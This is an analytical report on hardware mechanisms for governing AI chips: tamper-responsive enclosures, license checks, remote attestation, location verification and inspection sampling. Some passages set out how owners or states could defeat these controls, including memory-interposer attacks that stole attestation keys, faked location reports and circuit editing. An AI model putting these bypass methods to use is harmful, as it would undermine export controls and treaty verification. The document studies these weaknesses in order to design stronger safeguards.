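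The wall could go between the chip and its cooler. The interim report calculates that with a copper wall 2 centimeters thick on a 700-watt, 820-square-millimeter chip, the inner side of the wall would be about 42°C hotter than the outer side. With the outer side at 20°C, the chip would reach 62°C. A chip can tolerate that, but the calculation leaves out the sensing mesh and the joints between layers. Flexible circuit boards use plastics that conduct heat very poorly. For example, a plastic layer 0.1 millimeters thick, with a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per meter per degree, would add more than 400°C on the same chip. A mesh in this position would therefore need a very different material from the meshes that researchers have tested in ordinary covers.

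The other option is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and let air or liquid carry the heat out through sizable openings. If water warms by 10°C as it passes a 1,200-watt chip, about 1.7 liters per minute must flow through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with a porous barrier that lets coolant through but blocks any straight path for a tool. For air cooling, the barrier could be a metal-coated foam whose exact shape the radio sensor would monitor. Moving air, vibration and dust would also affect the radio signal, and Staat's team had already found a running server harder to monitor.

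A closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure would avoid the openings by passing its heat through a metal heat exchanger in the wall to a second loop outside. But any pump inside the enclosure would be another part that could fail where no technician could reach it.

### One chip or a whole rack

A larger enclosure is easier to design because it can follow the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack instead of fitting closely around a particular chip. Petrie and Aarne mention an entire data center as the extreme case. However, the more chips an enclosure holds, the sooner one of them will need repair.

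Accelerators fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to hardware. Only some faults require someone to replace a part. If 5 percent of accelerators fail permanently each year, a sealed rack of 72 has about a 2.5 percent chance (0.95<sup>72</sup>) of getting through its first year without a failure. At that rate, the manufacturer would have to seal in about 88 accelerators to have 72 working on average after four years.

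Petrie and Aarne propose spares of this kind, like the extra memory that solid-state drives contain to replace worn-out parts. They think spares would suit the NVL72, where all the GPUs connect through central switches. In Google's systems, accelerators pass data to their neighbors in a grid, so a single failure disrupts the routes that other chips use.

If each enclosure held one accelerator, a technician could swap a faulty unit in the usual way, without opening it. An attacker who defeated one enclosure would also gain only one accelerator instead of 72. But data moving between accelerators would then travel outside the enclosures, where the owner could try to read or change it, so the guarantee processors would have to encrypt it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3 percent of the chip's computing power. If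 the enclosure left the chip's main memory outside, encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11 percent.

Nvidia is already building some of this encryption for commercial reasons. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Encrypting these connections makes small enclosures more practical, since chips in separate enclosures could exchange data safely, but it doesn't protect the chips themselves from an owner who opens them.

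Suppose a false alarm makes each enclosure destroy its contents once in 1,000 years. A company with 100,000 individually enclosed accelerators would lose about 100 a year. If it enclosed them in racks of 72 instead, it would lose about the same number, but a whole rack at a time, about 1.4 times a year. A false alarm would cost less if the enclosure only erased the chips' keys, because the manufacturer could supply new keys. The manufacturer would then need a way to tell an honest customer from an owner who had tampered with a chip and wanted it restored.

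### What certified enclosures have withstood

At level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140, an enclosure must be very likely to detect penetration from any direction, and the device must then immediately erase its unprotected secrets. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with this rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four. They found little public information about how the protections work, probably because manufacturers rely partly on secrecy.

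In the best-known break of an IBM coprocessor, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at the University of Cambridge extracted keys from the IBM 4758 in 2001 without opening it. The 4758 was an earlier card whose hardware had a level 4 certificate. They exploited the commands that IBM's key management software accepted, so the enclosure was never disturbed and did not react. The attack needed about 20 minutes of access to the card, the permissions of one insider, a circuit board that cost about $1,000 and roughly two days of computing. The certificate covered the hardware and its basic software but not the key management software, which IBM could correct.

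This is a warning for the flexHEG design, whose guarantee processor has to accept licenses, updates and descriptions of jobs from an owner who may be hostile. A bug in any program that handles these inputs could let the owner bypass the rules without setting off a sensor. A fixed license check accepts only a few simple messages, so reviewers can examine it more thoroughly.

In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, also at Cambridge, found a different weakness in two models of payment terminal that were common in British shops and had passed the payment industry's security evaluation. Both had sensors that erased the keys when someone opened the case, but card data traveled unencrypted along a connection that the sensors didn't fully protect. The researchers could reach that connection with a tool as simple as a paper clip or a needle and record card details and PINs, without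 extracting the keys or stopping the terminal from working.

Accelerators have far more connections than payment terminals, so their designers have more chances to leave something important unprotected. FIPS certification wouldn't show that a chip stays disabled, because it tests whether a device erases its secrets. Petrie and colleagues suggest a modified version of the standard for flexHEGs. For licensing, the standard would also have to test whether the accelerator still computes after the tamper response, including after a skilled attempt to repair it.

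### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has long put locks on valuable equipment in case the wrong people get hold of it. In the early 1960s it kept nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, where the few American guards might not have been able to stop the host country's forces from seizing them. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for these weapons. A locked weapon could not be armed without a code, which the people holding the weapon did not have. Later versions disabled the weapon after several wrong codes, and designers placed the lock deep inside the weapon so that a thief could not simply wire around it.

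This is a useful precedent for building a lock into a device's essential parts. But the weapons had guards, and a lock only had to delay a thief until American forces could recover or destroy the weapon. An accelerator's owner has no such deadline and can practice on many identical units. The chips must also run at full power every day and sell at a commercial price. Much of the locks' design remains secret, so the lack of a publicly known failure is weak evidence that they would resist a state with years to study them.

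### Prototypes and the problem of states

Developers have started to build parts of a flexHEG. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described an effort to assemble a proof of concept from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend the proof of concept to meet all their security requirements. A team listed in PL Network's directory says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, and raised philanthropic funding.

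The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h claims that its product prevents even nanometer-scale changes to AI chips. At the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference, a speaker presented research on using commercially available products to make GPUs destroy themselves, and described the result as practical and immediately deployable. These are the developers' own claims, and no group appears to have published an independent test in which skilled attackers tried to open a protected, running data center accelerator.

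Such a test would matter because the flexHEG researchers have become less optimistic that enclosures can withstand states. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", though they could not estimate the cost of compromising each additional device. They cite no particular experiment that changed their minds, so this is an informed judgment, not a measurement. They also mention rumors of secret US government projects with stronger defenses.

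A state might be able to introduce a weakness instead of having to find one. Petrie and Aarne note that countries subject to a treaty may help design the enclosure, and that one of them could steer the design toward a wall vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. Publishing the design would help the other countries look for such weaknesses, but it would also give every attacker the plans. Makers of the best enclosures today avoid publishing their designs.

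The authors' development plan reflects these doubts. It starts with an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering, which they think could be ready in one to three years and would take two to ten person-years of work to adapt from existing methods. They would pursue a tamper-responsive enclosure that could resist an openly hostile state as a separate project, and only if a promising approach appears. They suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge whether such an enclosure is feasible, but a rival state would then have to rely on an assessment it could not check.

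## Detecting tampering by remote proof and by inspection

An enclosure that records tampering is useful only if somebody examines it and can act on what they find. Renewable licenses give the authorizer a way to act. Petrie and Aarne suggest that owners should get new licenses only after auditors have received evidence that they have followed the rules so far. The authorizer could then refuse new licenses to owners who send bad evidence or none, and their chips would stop when their allowance ran out.

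The evidence has to show where the chips are, as well as whether they are intact and what they are doing. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the compute governance researcher Erich Grunewald explains that smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor to import the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them to China. A chip that arrives this way could still have genuine firmware.

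### A signed report from the chip

In remote attestation, a chip sends a signed report on its own identity and state. The chipmaker gives each chip a secret key at the factory. Later, the authorizer sends the chip a nonce, a number used only once. The chip computes a hash of its firmware, a short number that changes if any part of the firmware changes. It then signs a report containing the hash, its settings and the nonce, using either the factory key or a key derived from it. The nonce proves that the report isn't a saved copy of an earlier one.

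The authorizer then has to establish that the signature came from a genuine chip. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes how this works on current server processors. The manufacturer issues a certificate for each chip's signing key, and a verifier follows a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer's root key. If the chain is valid, the verifier compares the firmware and settings in the report with those it expects. Petrie's checks for stockpiled licenses and old firmware would rely on such reports.

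A chip can only report what it can measure, such as a hash of its firmware. It can't examine its own wiring, so if its owner rewired a security block with an ion beam, the chip could still send an accurate report of genuine firmware. Sensors in an enclosure could supply some of the missing information if the chip included their readings in the report.

Proving what a chip has been used for is harder. Ansari lists claims a developer might want to prove without revealing the model, such as that its training stayed under a compute threshold or did not use a prohibited dataset. The program that does the work would have to run in a protected environment and appear in the signed report. Ansari thinks this needs more research before regulators could rely on it for AI accelerators.

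Another approach is to check a record of the training. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model and notes which data came next. A verifier repeats a few stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved copies. Yonadav Shavit has proposed a version for regulators, in which the chip's firmware records a hash of the model at intervals, and inspectors later collect the records from a sample of chips. The developer would have to show that its declared training runs produced those hashes. But Ansari notes that nobody has yet proved such protocols secure, and an owner who had replaced the firmware could leave anything out of the record.

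Evidence about a workload on Nvidia's H100 also depends on the CPU, which another company makes. Nertney explains that the GPU's confidential mode works only with a CPU that has similar protections, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. These features isolate a virtual machine from everything else on the server, including the server's operating system. Software inside the virtual machine checks the GPU's report and encrypts the data it sends to the GPU. An owner who can break the CPU's protection can lie about the workload even if the GPU is intact.

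### Locating a chip by signal delay

A signed reply can also show that a chip is within a certain distance. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but he can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites a cost estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. Transformer reports an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is small compared with the $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that, according to the same article, smugglers took to China in three months. Developers have already demonstrated the method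 on H100s using Google's ordinary cloud servers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could let companies keep selling to third countries, because a government could deactivate any chips that were then moved to a forbidden country. The method fails if an owner copies the chip's signing key, because he could put the copy in an ordinary computer at the declared address and run the chip anywhere.

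### The memory attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three physical attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, on the CPUs that confidential computing relies on. Each used an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory modules and their sockets. The processor encrypts protected data before sending it to memory, but Sakurai explains that on current server processors, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. Someone watching the connection can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them.

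| Attack | Target | Cost of equipment | What the researchers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | A key that signs attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Ability to read and change protected memory on Intel's processors, and to defeat attestation on AMD's |
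| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on newer servers with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and other signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors |

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their setup cheaply from secondhand equipment and basic soldering tools, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, which an owner has. The Intel machines were fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust status, so checking the reports against Intel's records would not have revealed anything wrong.

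Chuang and colleagues then used a stolen Intel key to get past Nvidia's attestation. They passed off a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own and ran GPU workloads without protection while the checks still passed. The Hacker News (2025) said the attack could be used to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing.

But the key in the TEE.fail attack belonged to the CPU. An authorizer can still trust a GPU's signed statement about its own firmware as long as the GPU's key is safe, but not anything the CPU attests to, such as which program was running or which GPU was in the machine. TEE.fail therefore does the most damage to evidence about what owners use their chips for. Obtaining the GPU's key would take a separate attack, and the interposer might not help, because the H100's memory shares a package with the processor and has no socket. Even so, researchers had already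 obtained AMD's attestation secrets by glitching, so an authorizer should not assume that a key is safe just because it never leaves the chip.

The manufacturers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel says that WireTap and Battering RAM are outside what its memory encryption protects against, and that it does not plan to list them in the public catalog of security vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later attack, and Chuang and colleagues report that AMD also considers such attacks out of scope. This position is reasonable for a product that protects cloud customers, because the cloud company guards the building, but it does not help an authorizer who suspects whoever controls the building.

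Some of Intel's newer Xeon processors can check whether protected memory has changed, which Intel says gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel makes no such claim for attacks in which the device only observes memory traffic, as in WireTap and TEE.fail. It has also indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks because its encryption changed with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel has since discontinued it. Sakurai concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

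### Statements about who holds the machine

Since the processors will stay vulnerable, their users have started to check who has physical access to them. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now accept only machines in recognized clouds, or particular CPUs they know are in secure places. Intel has proposed a standard format for this assurance. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a machine with a particular ID belongs to a named owner. AMD has a similar feature for cloud companies that register with it. Sakurai proposes a version that works with several manufacturers' processors and adds only about five milliseconds to each check.

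All of these methods assume that the organization running the machine is honest. Sakurai's design explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines. In a license scheme the owner is the suspect, so the owner's signature on such a statement would not make it more credible.

But inspectors could use the same technique. They could record each chip's ID during a visit and sign the statements themselves, and the authorizer could accept reports only from chips on their list. Sakurai points out that the manufacturer's certificate ties an attestation key to the machine it came from. An owner could therefore use a stolen key to impersonate only one chip on the list, and would need 10,000 keys to fake reports for 10,000 chips. Without a list, the owner could use a single stolen key to fake reports for any number of machines.

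These statements would need to expire quickly. Intel's software gives them a default lifetime of five years, and its draft includes no built-in way to withdraw one early. A chip could leave the country the week after an inspection and remain on the list until the statement expired. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods, and an inspectorate would probably want to match them to its inspection schedule.

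### Why a forged report does not unlock a chip

An owner who steals a chip's attestation key can deceive the authorizer with forged reports, but he can't sign a license, because no chip holds the authorizer's private key. If the authorizer refuses to renew the license, the chip will still stop.

A forged report is harmful because it misleads the authorizer into issuing a genuine license. Suppose an owner extracts the keys from 1,000 chips in Malaysia and moves all the chips to a forbidden country. A few ordinary computers left in Malaysia could answer the location checks using those keys, and the authorizer would keep renewing licenses it should refuse.

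But the owner has to keep up the deception at every renewal. If an informant or a customs officer exposes him, the authorizer can stop renewing, and the chips will halt once they have used up their remaining allowance. Exposure would not halt the chips of an owner who had bypassed the license check itself. Attacking the attestation evidence therefore gains the owner less than attacking the license check, although it is easier.

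### Recognizing a chip without a key

Manufacturing makes every chip slightly different, and these differences can serve as a fingerprint that identifies the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose using this fingerprint in location checks, because an owner with physical access may be able to extract a key. They wrote a function that the GPU runs from a chosen starting number, or seed, to produce its fingerprint.

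Tee and Happel collected ten fingerprints for each GPU and seed, then stored eight as references and used the other two as tests. They matched each test fingerprint to the closest reference with the same seed, and that reference came from the correct GPU 98.8 percent of the time. When they used whichever of the two test fingerprints matched better, they identified the GPU every time.

Tee and Happel describe these as small-scale tests, so the perfect score is encouraging but doesn't establish how the method would work on a large fleet. An experiment with 300 attempts and no errors, for example, would still be consistent with an error rate of about 1 percent. If the 98.8 percent figure held in a data center with 100,000 GPUs, about 1,200 would get the wrong match at each check. The figure might also fall, because a larger fleet contains more GPUs with similar fingerprints. The authorizer would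 also need a rule for rejecting unknown GPUs, since even an unregistered GPU would have a closest match.

A hostile owner could also run a GPU at an unusual temperature to alter its fingerprint, or try to write a program that imitates a particular GPU. If the time needed to compute a fingerprint varies, location checks become less precise, because each millisecond of uncertainty adds 150 kilometers to the possible distance. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a related method that uses timing measurements of a GPU's memory and needs no manufacturer's key. The paper acknowledges that an adversary can evade location estimates based on network delay.

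### Seals, cameras and opened chips

Remote evidence always passes through equipment that the owner controls, so an authorizer would also want people to inspect the chips in person. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, unlike most of the mechanisms a treaty would need. However, it takes a lot of labor and shows nothing about what happens between visits.

Seals and cameras are meant to detect tampering between visits. A seal must make it impossible to open a server or rack and close it again without leaving a trace, but it does not have to be strong. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has long used metal seals with random marks inside. The agency photographs the marks before an inspector attaches the seal, and compares them with the photograph after the inspector brings the seal back.

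Seals have a poor record of detecting tampering. In the 1990s, Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied 94 types of seal, including some that the US government had developed, and defeated all of them with quick, cheap and simple methods. The more expensive seals were not reliably more secure. The researchers thought that small changes to many of the seals, or to how people used them, would greatly improve security. An inspector who only glances at a seal to check that it is there will miss a good replacement.

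Data centers would also have to break their seals often. If 5 percent of accelerators needed replacing each year, a site with 100,000 would have about 14 lawful openings a day. Inspectors could not attend them all. They could require technicians to work in front of a camera and record the ID of every part they removed, but somebody would have to review the footage and protect the camera from tampering.

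For a more thorough inspection, inspectors could take some chips to a laboratory, open them and compare their circuits with a trusted reference. This should reveal ion-beam edits if the inspectors look in the right places. It may miss a voltage glitch, which can leave the circuit unchanged. It may also miss an interposer, which need not mark the processor and which the owner could remove before the inspectors arrived. A surprise visit or a seal on the server case may provide better evidence of these two attacks than laboratory inspection.

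### How many chips to inspect

Opening a chip usually destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Let *f* be the share of chips that the owner has tampered with, and *d* the chance that inspectors spot the tampering when they examine an affected chip. The chance that one randomly chosen chip reveals tampering is *fd*. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* chips does so is

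1 − (1 − *fd*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If an owner has altered 5 percent of his chips, inspectors who never miss an alteration need to examine 59 chips for a 95 percent chance of catching him. If they spot only half of the alterations, they need to examine 119. The table gives the sample size needed for the same chance in other cases.

| Share of chips altered | Inspectors spot every alteration | They spot half | They spot one in ten |
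|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

The number of chips inspectors need to open barely depends on the size of the owner's fleet, as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample. This makes inspection practical for large fleets. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, opening 59 chips would destroy about $1.8 million worth of hardware, or 0.06 percent of a 100,000-chip fleet.

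However, a large owner can do more harm with a smaller share of his chips. Petrie's goal was to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips. Those chips would be 10 percent of a fleet of 100,000, and inspectors who miss nothing would need to sample only 29. In a national stock of 10 million, they would be 0.1 percent, and the inspectors would need to sample 2,995. An authorizer that wants to prevent the unauthorized use of a fixed number of chips therefore has to inspect more as the stock grows.

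The formula also assumes that inspectors have an independent chance of detecting tampering on each altered chip, which may be wrong. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that they know how to recognize the owner's method. If they don't, they will miss it on every chip, so no sample size can raise the overall chance of detection above 50 percent. The 119 in the table applies only if they miss half of the altered chips for reasons that affect each chip independently, such as a poor image.

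Inspectors must also choose the sample themselves, from a complete list. An owner who chooses which racks to open can keep the altered chips elsewhere, and chips he never declared will not be on the list, so registries and manufacturers' sales records are as important as the laboratory. Inspectors would also need a second, more careful test before accusing a government of cheating. If they wrongly suspected 1 percent of untouched chips, a sample of 119 from an honest owner would produce at least one false alarm about 70 percent of the time.

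### Tamper evidence as the standard for states

Ansari argues for tamper evidence as the standard against states because of the cost of altering chips one at a time. Regulators might have nothing to use if they accepted only unbreakable hardware. But if editing thousands of chips is uneconomic even for a state, the hardware only needs to ensure that an inspection would probably reveal tampering, through a cross-section of a sampled chip or a discrepancy in the chip registry.

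Nuclear inspection is the model for combining methods. The IAEA uses visits, accounts of declared material, remote cameras, environmental samples and satellite images, so a state that wants to cheat has to evade all of them. Ansari compares a chip registry to the nuclear accounts, and the monitoring of electricity use to environmental sampling. Using several methods would also make sense for chips, because an operator who forged attestation reports would still have to explain why a data center used far more power than its declared chips needed.

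Ansari also notes several limits to the comparison. Nuclear material gives off radiation that detectors can pick up at a border, and chips do not. The IAEA works only with the consent of the states it inspects. Model weights can also be copied, which makes late detection much less useful. The IAEA aims to detect diversion of the most weapon-ready material within about a month. On the illustrative figures used earlier, an owner with 100,000 chips could pass the AI Act's training threshold in 28 hours. Inspectors who discovered this a month later could stop the next training run but could not recover every copy of the model.

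Inspection is also weak against a backdoor inserted before the chips leave the factory, because the sampled chips will all match one another. Inspectors would have to compare them with an audited design, as Petrie proposes.

The argument still largely holds for a covert owner, who can't be sure which chips the inspectors will choose or what they know how to find. A chance of detection far below 95 percent might deter a government that expected to lose its supply of new accelerators if caught. The evidence also doesn't need to be conclusive, because a missing chip or a broken seal gives the authorizer grounds to withhold the next license until the owner explains.

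Detection may not stop an owner who is willing to tamper openly. In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site, interfered with the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The agency knew almost immediately, as the seals and cameras were meant to ensure, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

An authorizer facing an owner like this could refuse him licenses, spare parts and new chips. Refusing licenses would stop every chip whose license check still worked. If he had altered only 1,000 chips out of 100,000, he would lose the other 99,000, but if he could bypass the check on all of them, the refusal would have no effect. Only an enclosure that disables the chip when opened could add a penalty that doesn't depend on the authorizer. Refusing spare parts would take years to have much effect. If 5 percent of the remaining chips failed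 each year, 81 percent would still work after four years. Refusing new chips would do more harm, but his old ones would lose their value for frontier work gradually over several years.

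## What it costs to unlock chips in bulk

An owner who is refused licenses can keep using only the chips whose license check he can bypass, so how many chips he can unlock matters more than whether he can unlock one. Petrie therefore aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. A single chip is far short of what large-scale training uses. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the leading systems at more than 100,000. Secrets are harder to protect in this respect because, as Petrie and Aarne note, a thief who wants a model's weights may need to break into only one device.

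However, a developer can do a lot with fewer than 10,000 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. An owner with 9,999 unlocked chips could do four such runs at once. At the frontier, 10,000 chips matter less each year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data center had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, so in ten months 10,000 H100s went from an eighth of the largest data center's computing power to a thirtieth. A limit on total computing power would be more consistent than a limit on the number of chips, because each newer chip does more work.

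### Development cost and cost per chip

An attacker has to pay once to develop a method, and then pay again each time he applies it to a chip. Let *F* be the development cost, *c* the cost of applying the method to one chip, *P* the price of a chip, *N* the number of chips he attacks, and *y* the share that still work afterwards. He spends *N*(*P* + *c*) + *F* in total and ends up with *Ny* usable chips, so each usable chip costs him

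(*P* + *c*)/*y* + *F*/(*Ny*)

Suppose a chip costs $30,000, the price that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses for an H100. The other inputs are invented for illustration. If development costs $200 million, the work on each chip costs $5,000 and 80 percent of chips survive, an attacker pays $68,750 per usable chip if he buys 10,000 chips and $46,250 if he buys 100,000. The smaller operation costs $550 million in total, within the $1 billion budget of Petrie's main attacker.

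Development adds $25,000 to the cost of each usable chip in the smaller operation and $2,500 in the larger one. The other $43,750 per usable chip stays the same however many chips the attacker targets. Each row of the table changes one part of the example, except the software-flaw row, which changes two.

| Illustrative case | Cost per usable chip, 10,000 attacked | Cost per usable chip, 100,000 attacked |
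|---|---|---|
| As above | $68,750 | $46,250 |
| Development costs $2 billion | $293,750 | $68,750 |
| Work on each chip costs $50,000 | $125,000 | $102,500 |
| Only 20 percent of chips survive | $275,000 | $185,000 |
| A software flaw opens every chip (*c* = 0, *y* = 1) | $50,000 | $32,000 |
| The owner already has the chips (*P* = 0) | $31,250 | $8,750 |

A design that is merely hard to understand raises the cost of developing an attack, which deters a gang with a few racks much more than a government with a national stock of chips. To deter the government, designers have to make unlocking each chip expensive or likely to ruin the chip.

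The last row describes a state that has left a treaty and can no longer get licenses. It has already paid for its chips, and they are useless while locked, so it loses little by ruining some of them. It will unlock them if that costs less than getting computing power elsewhere. In the example, it could recover 80,000 chips for $8,750 each, less than a third of the price of new ones.

### Why circuit editing takes so long

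Petrie's security blocks are meant to force the owner to do a great deal of work on each chip. Suppose each chip needs 1,000 circuit edits with an ion beam, and each edit takes an hour. One machine running day and night would need six weeks per chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips would take 10 million machine-hours, or about 1,140 machine-years. An owner with 1,000 machines could finish in 14 months. An owner with 100 machines would need more than 11 years, and the chips would be long out of date by then.

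This would also cost far more than the $5,000 per chip in the example. At an illustrative $100 per machine-hour, the edits on one chip would cost $100,000. Even if each edit succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, only 37 percent of the chips would survive all 1,000 edits. With the same price and development cost as before, each usable chip would cost about $408,000 if the owner attacked 10,000 chips and $359,000 if he attacked 100,000.

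Work on this scale is also hard to hide. If one technician could look after ten machines, running 1,000 machines continuously would require 100 technicians on duty at all times and more than 400 employed in total. Petrie and Aarne think a company breaking domestic rules would involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might become a whistleblower. They mention Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in modifying cars to pass emissions tests. They think a state could use hundreds of specialists in secret, so it might manage the editing operation where a company could not.

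### What would make unlocking cheap

These costs depend heavily on the owner having to do slow, separate work on each chip. Several things could change that.

**Automation.** Chips of the same design are identical, so a machine could in principle repeat the same edits without an operator. If each edit took a minute instead of an hour, the job would take 19 machine-years instead of 1,140. Developing the automated process would cost more, but an owner with many chips could spread that cost across them.

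If one wire enabled all the security blocks, the owner would need only one edit per chip, and a single machine could edit all 10,000 chips in about 14 months. With a software flaw, the owner would need no edits.

An owner who steals the authorizer's private key can unlock chips without touching the hardware, so no chips are damaged. If Petrie's separate keys each covered one of ten equal batches, one stolen key would unlock a tenth of the chips, but a thief who got into a vault holding all ten keys could unlock every chip.

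**An insider** who leaked the chip's layout and the instructions for its test modes could save an attacker years of research. If that reduced the development cost in the first example from $200 million to $20 million, each usable chip would cost $22,500 less in an operation with 10,000 chips, but only $2,250 less in one with 100,000. Leaks therefore help small attackers most. If an insider plants a flaw, it helps every attacker who knows about it, large or small, because the flaw can also remove the work on each chip.

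An owner may also be able to evade the rules without unlocking anything. Petrie and Aarne warn that if a flexHEG restricted only large groups of chips, the owner could secretly add devices that connect groups he has declared separate. One such device could serve many chips, so the cost per chip might be very low.

### Whether physical attacks scale for a state

Ansari argues that circuit editing and probing "do not scale", even for states. The editing example supports this, since $408,000 is more than 13 times the price of the chip. But a government could still afford it. To get 10,000 usable chips, it would have to attack about 27,200 and spend around $3.7 billion. The hardware for leading AI supercomputers already costs billions, so a government with no other source of chips might accept that price.

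A state would probably first look for a cheaper method than editing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a government openly breaking a treaty might assign thousands of technical experts to search for flaws. They could exploit a flaw in the logic across the country's whole fleet, or use a flaw in the hardware to develop a standard process for disabling the mechanism chip by chip. The scale of this process would depend on how often it worked, how much equipment was available, and how much time and money each chip took.

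A large fleet also justifies a very large research budget. If a country with a million locked chips spent $5 billion on developing an attack and 80 percent of the chips survived, the development would add only $6,250 to the cost of each usable chip. Ansari's claim is therefore convincing for attacks that remain slow and delicate after years of development, but it doesn't settle whether a well-funded laboratory could find a faster, less delicate one.

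### Compromising the supply chain

A backdoor planted in a whole production run would cost almost nothing per chip to use, and Ansari considers it the more serious threat from states. The attacker would have to pay for the infiltration, but that could cost much less than a laboratory full of ion-beam machines.

A good backdoor could also look like an accident. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a component engineered so that, under particular conditions, electrical signals in one part disturb another. Every chip has some interference like this, so an auditor who noticed it might not suspect anything. Petrie and Aarne think it would be very hard to be confident that a complex design had no such weakness.

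But the state would have to act years in advance. It would need people in the right company before the design is final, and would then have to obtain chips from the affected production run. It would also risk a rival finding the same backdoor.

A smuggler with a contact in the supply chain might not need a backdoor, because he could take the accelerators before anyone adds the protection. Petrie and Aarne say this would be harder if the guarantee processor were on the accelerator's main chip, since the same photomasks would print both.

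If server makers were responsible for adding enclosures, the licensing scheme would depend on the honesty of their employees. Recent smuggling cases suggest that this is a real weakness. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a US indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which allegedly sent servers on to China. If the license check were built into the chips, diverted servers would still have it.

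### What an unlocked chip is worth

Nobody has a reason to spend more on unlocking a chip than the same computing power costs elsewhere. The most direct substitute now is a smuggled chip that never had a lock. Epoch AI lists two brokers' deals reported by journalists, one for 2,400 chips at $120 million and one for 4,800 at $230 million. That is about $50,000 and $48,000 per chip, though the prices may include servers.

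In the first example, unlocking 10,000 chips costs $68,750 for each usable one, so a buyer would do better to pay a smuggler $50,000 for an unlocked chip. Unlocking becomes cheaper than that only if he attacks more than 40,000 chips. A lock could therefore reduce smuggling even if a determined buyer could break it. A buyer planning to unlock 10,000 chips could pay at most $15,000 for each locked one, so a smuggler who had paid $30,000 each would lose half his money. A buyer planning to unlock 100,000 could pay up to $33,000 each, which would leave the smuggler only $3,000 per chip for his other costs and risk.

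The supply of chips without locks is large. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade records give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including direct purchases by universities and research institutions.

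Some buyers can also legally get chips without locks. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began considering export licenses for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which belongs to the same generation as the H100. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new rule could permit exports of up to one million chips to China. A Chinese company that can legally buy an H200 has little reason to pay a laboratory to unlock a chip.

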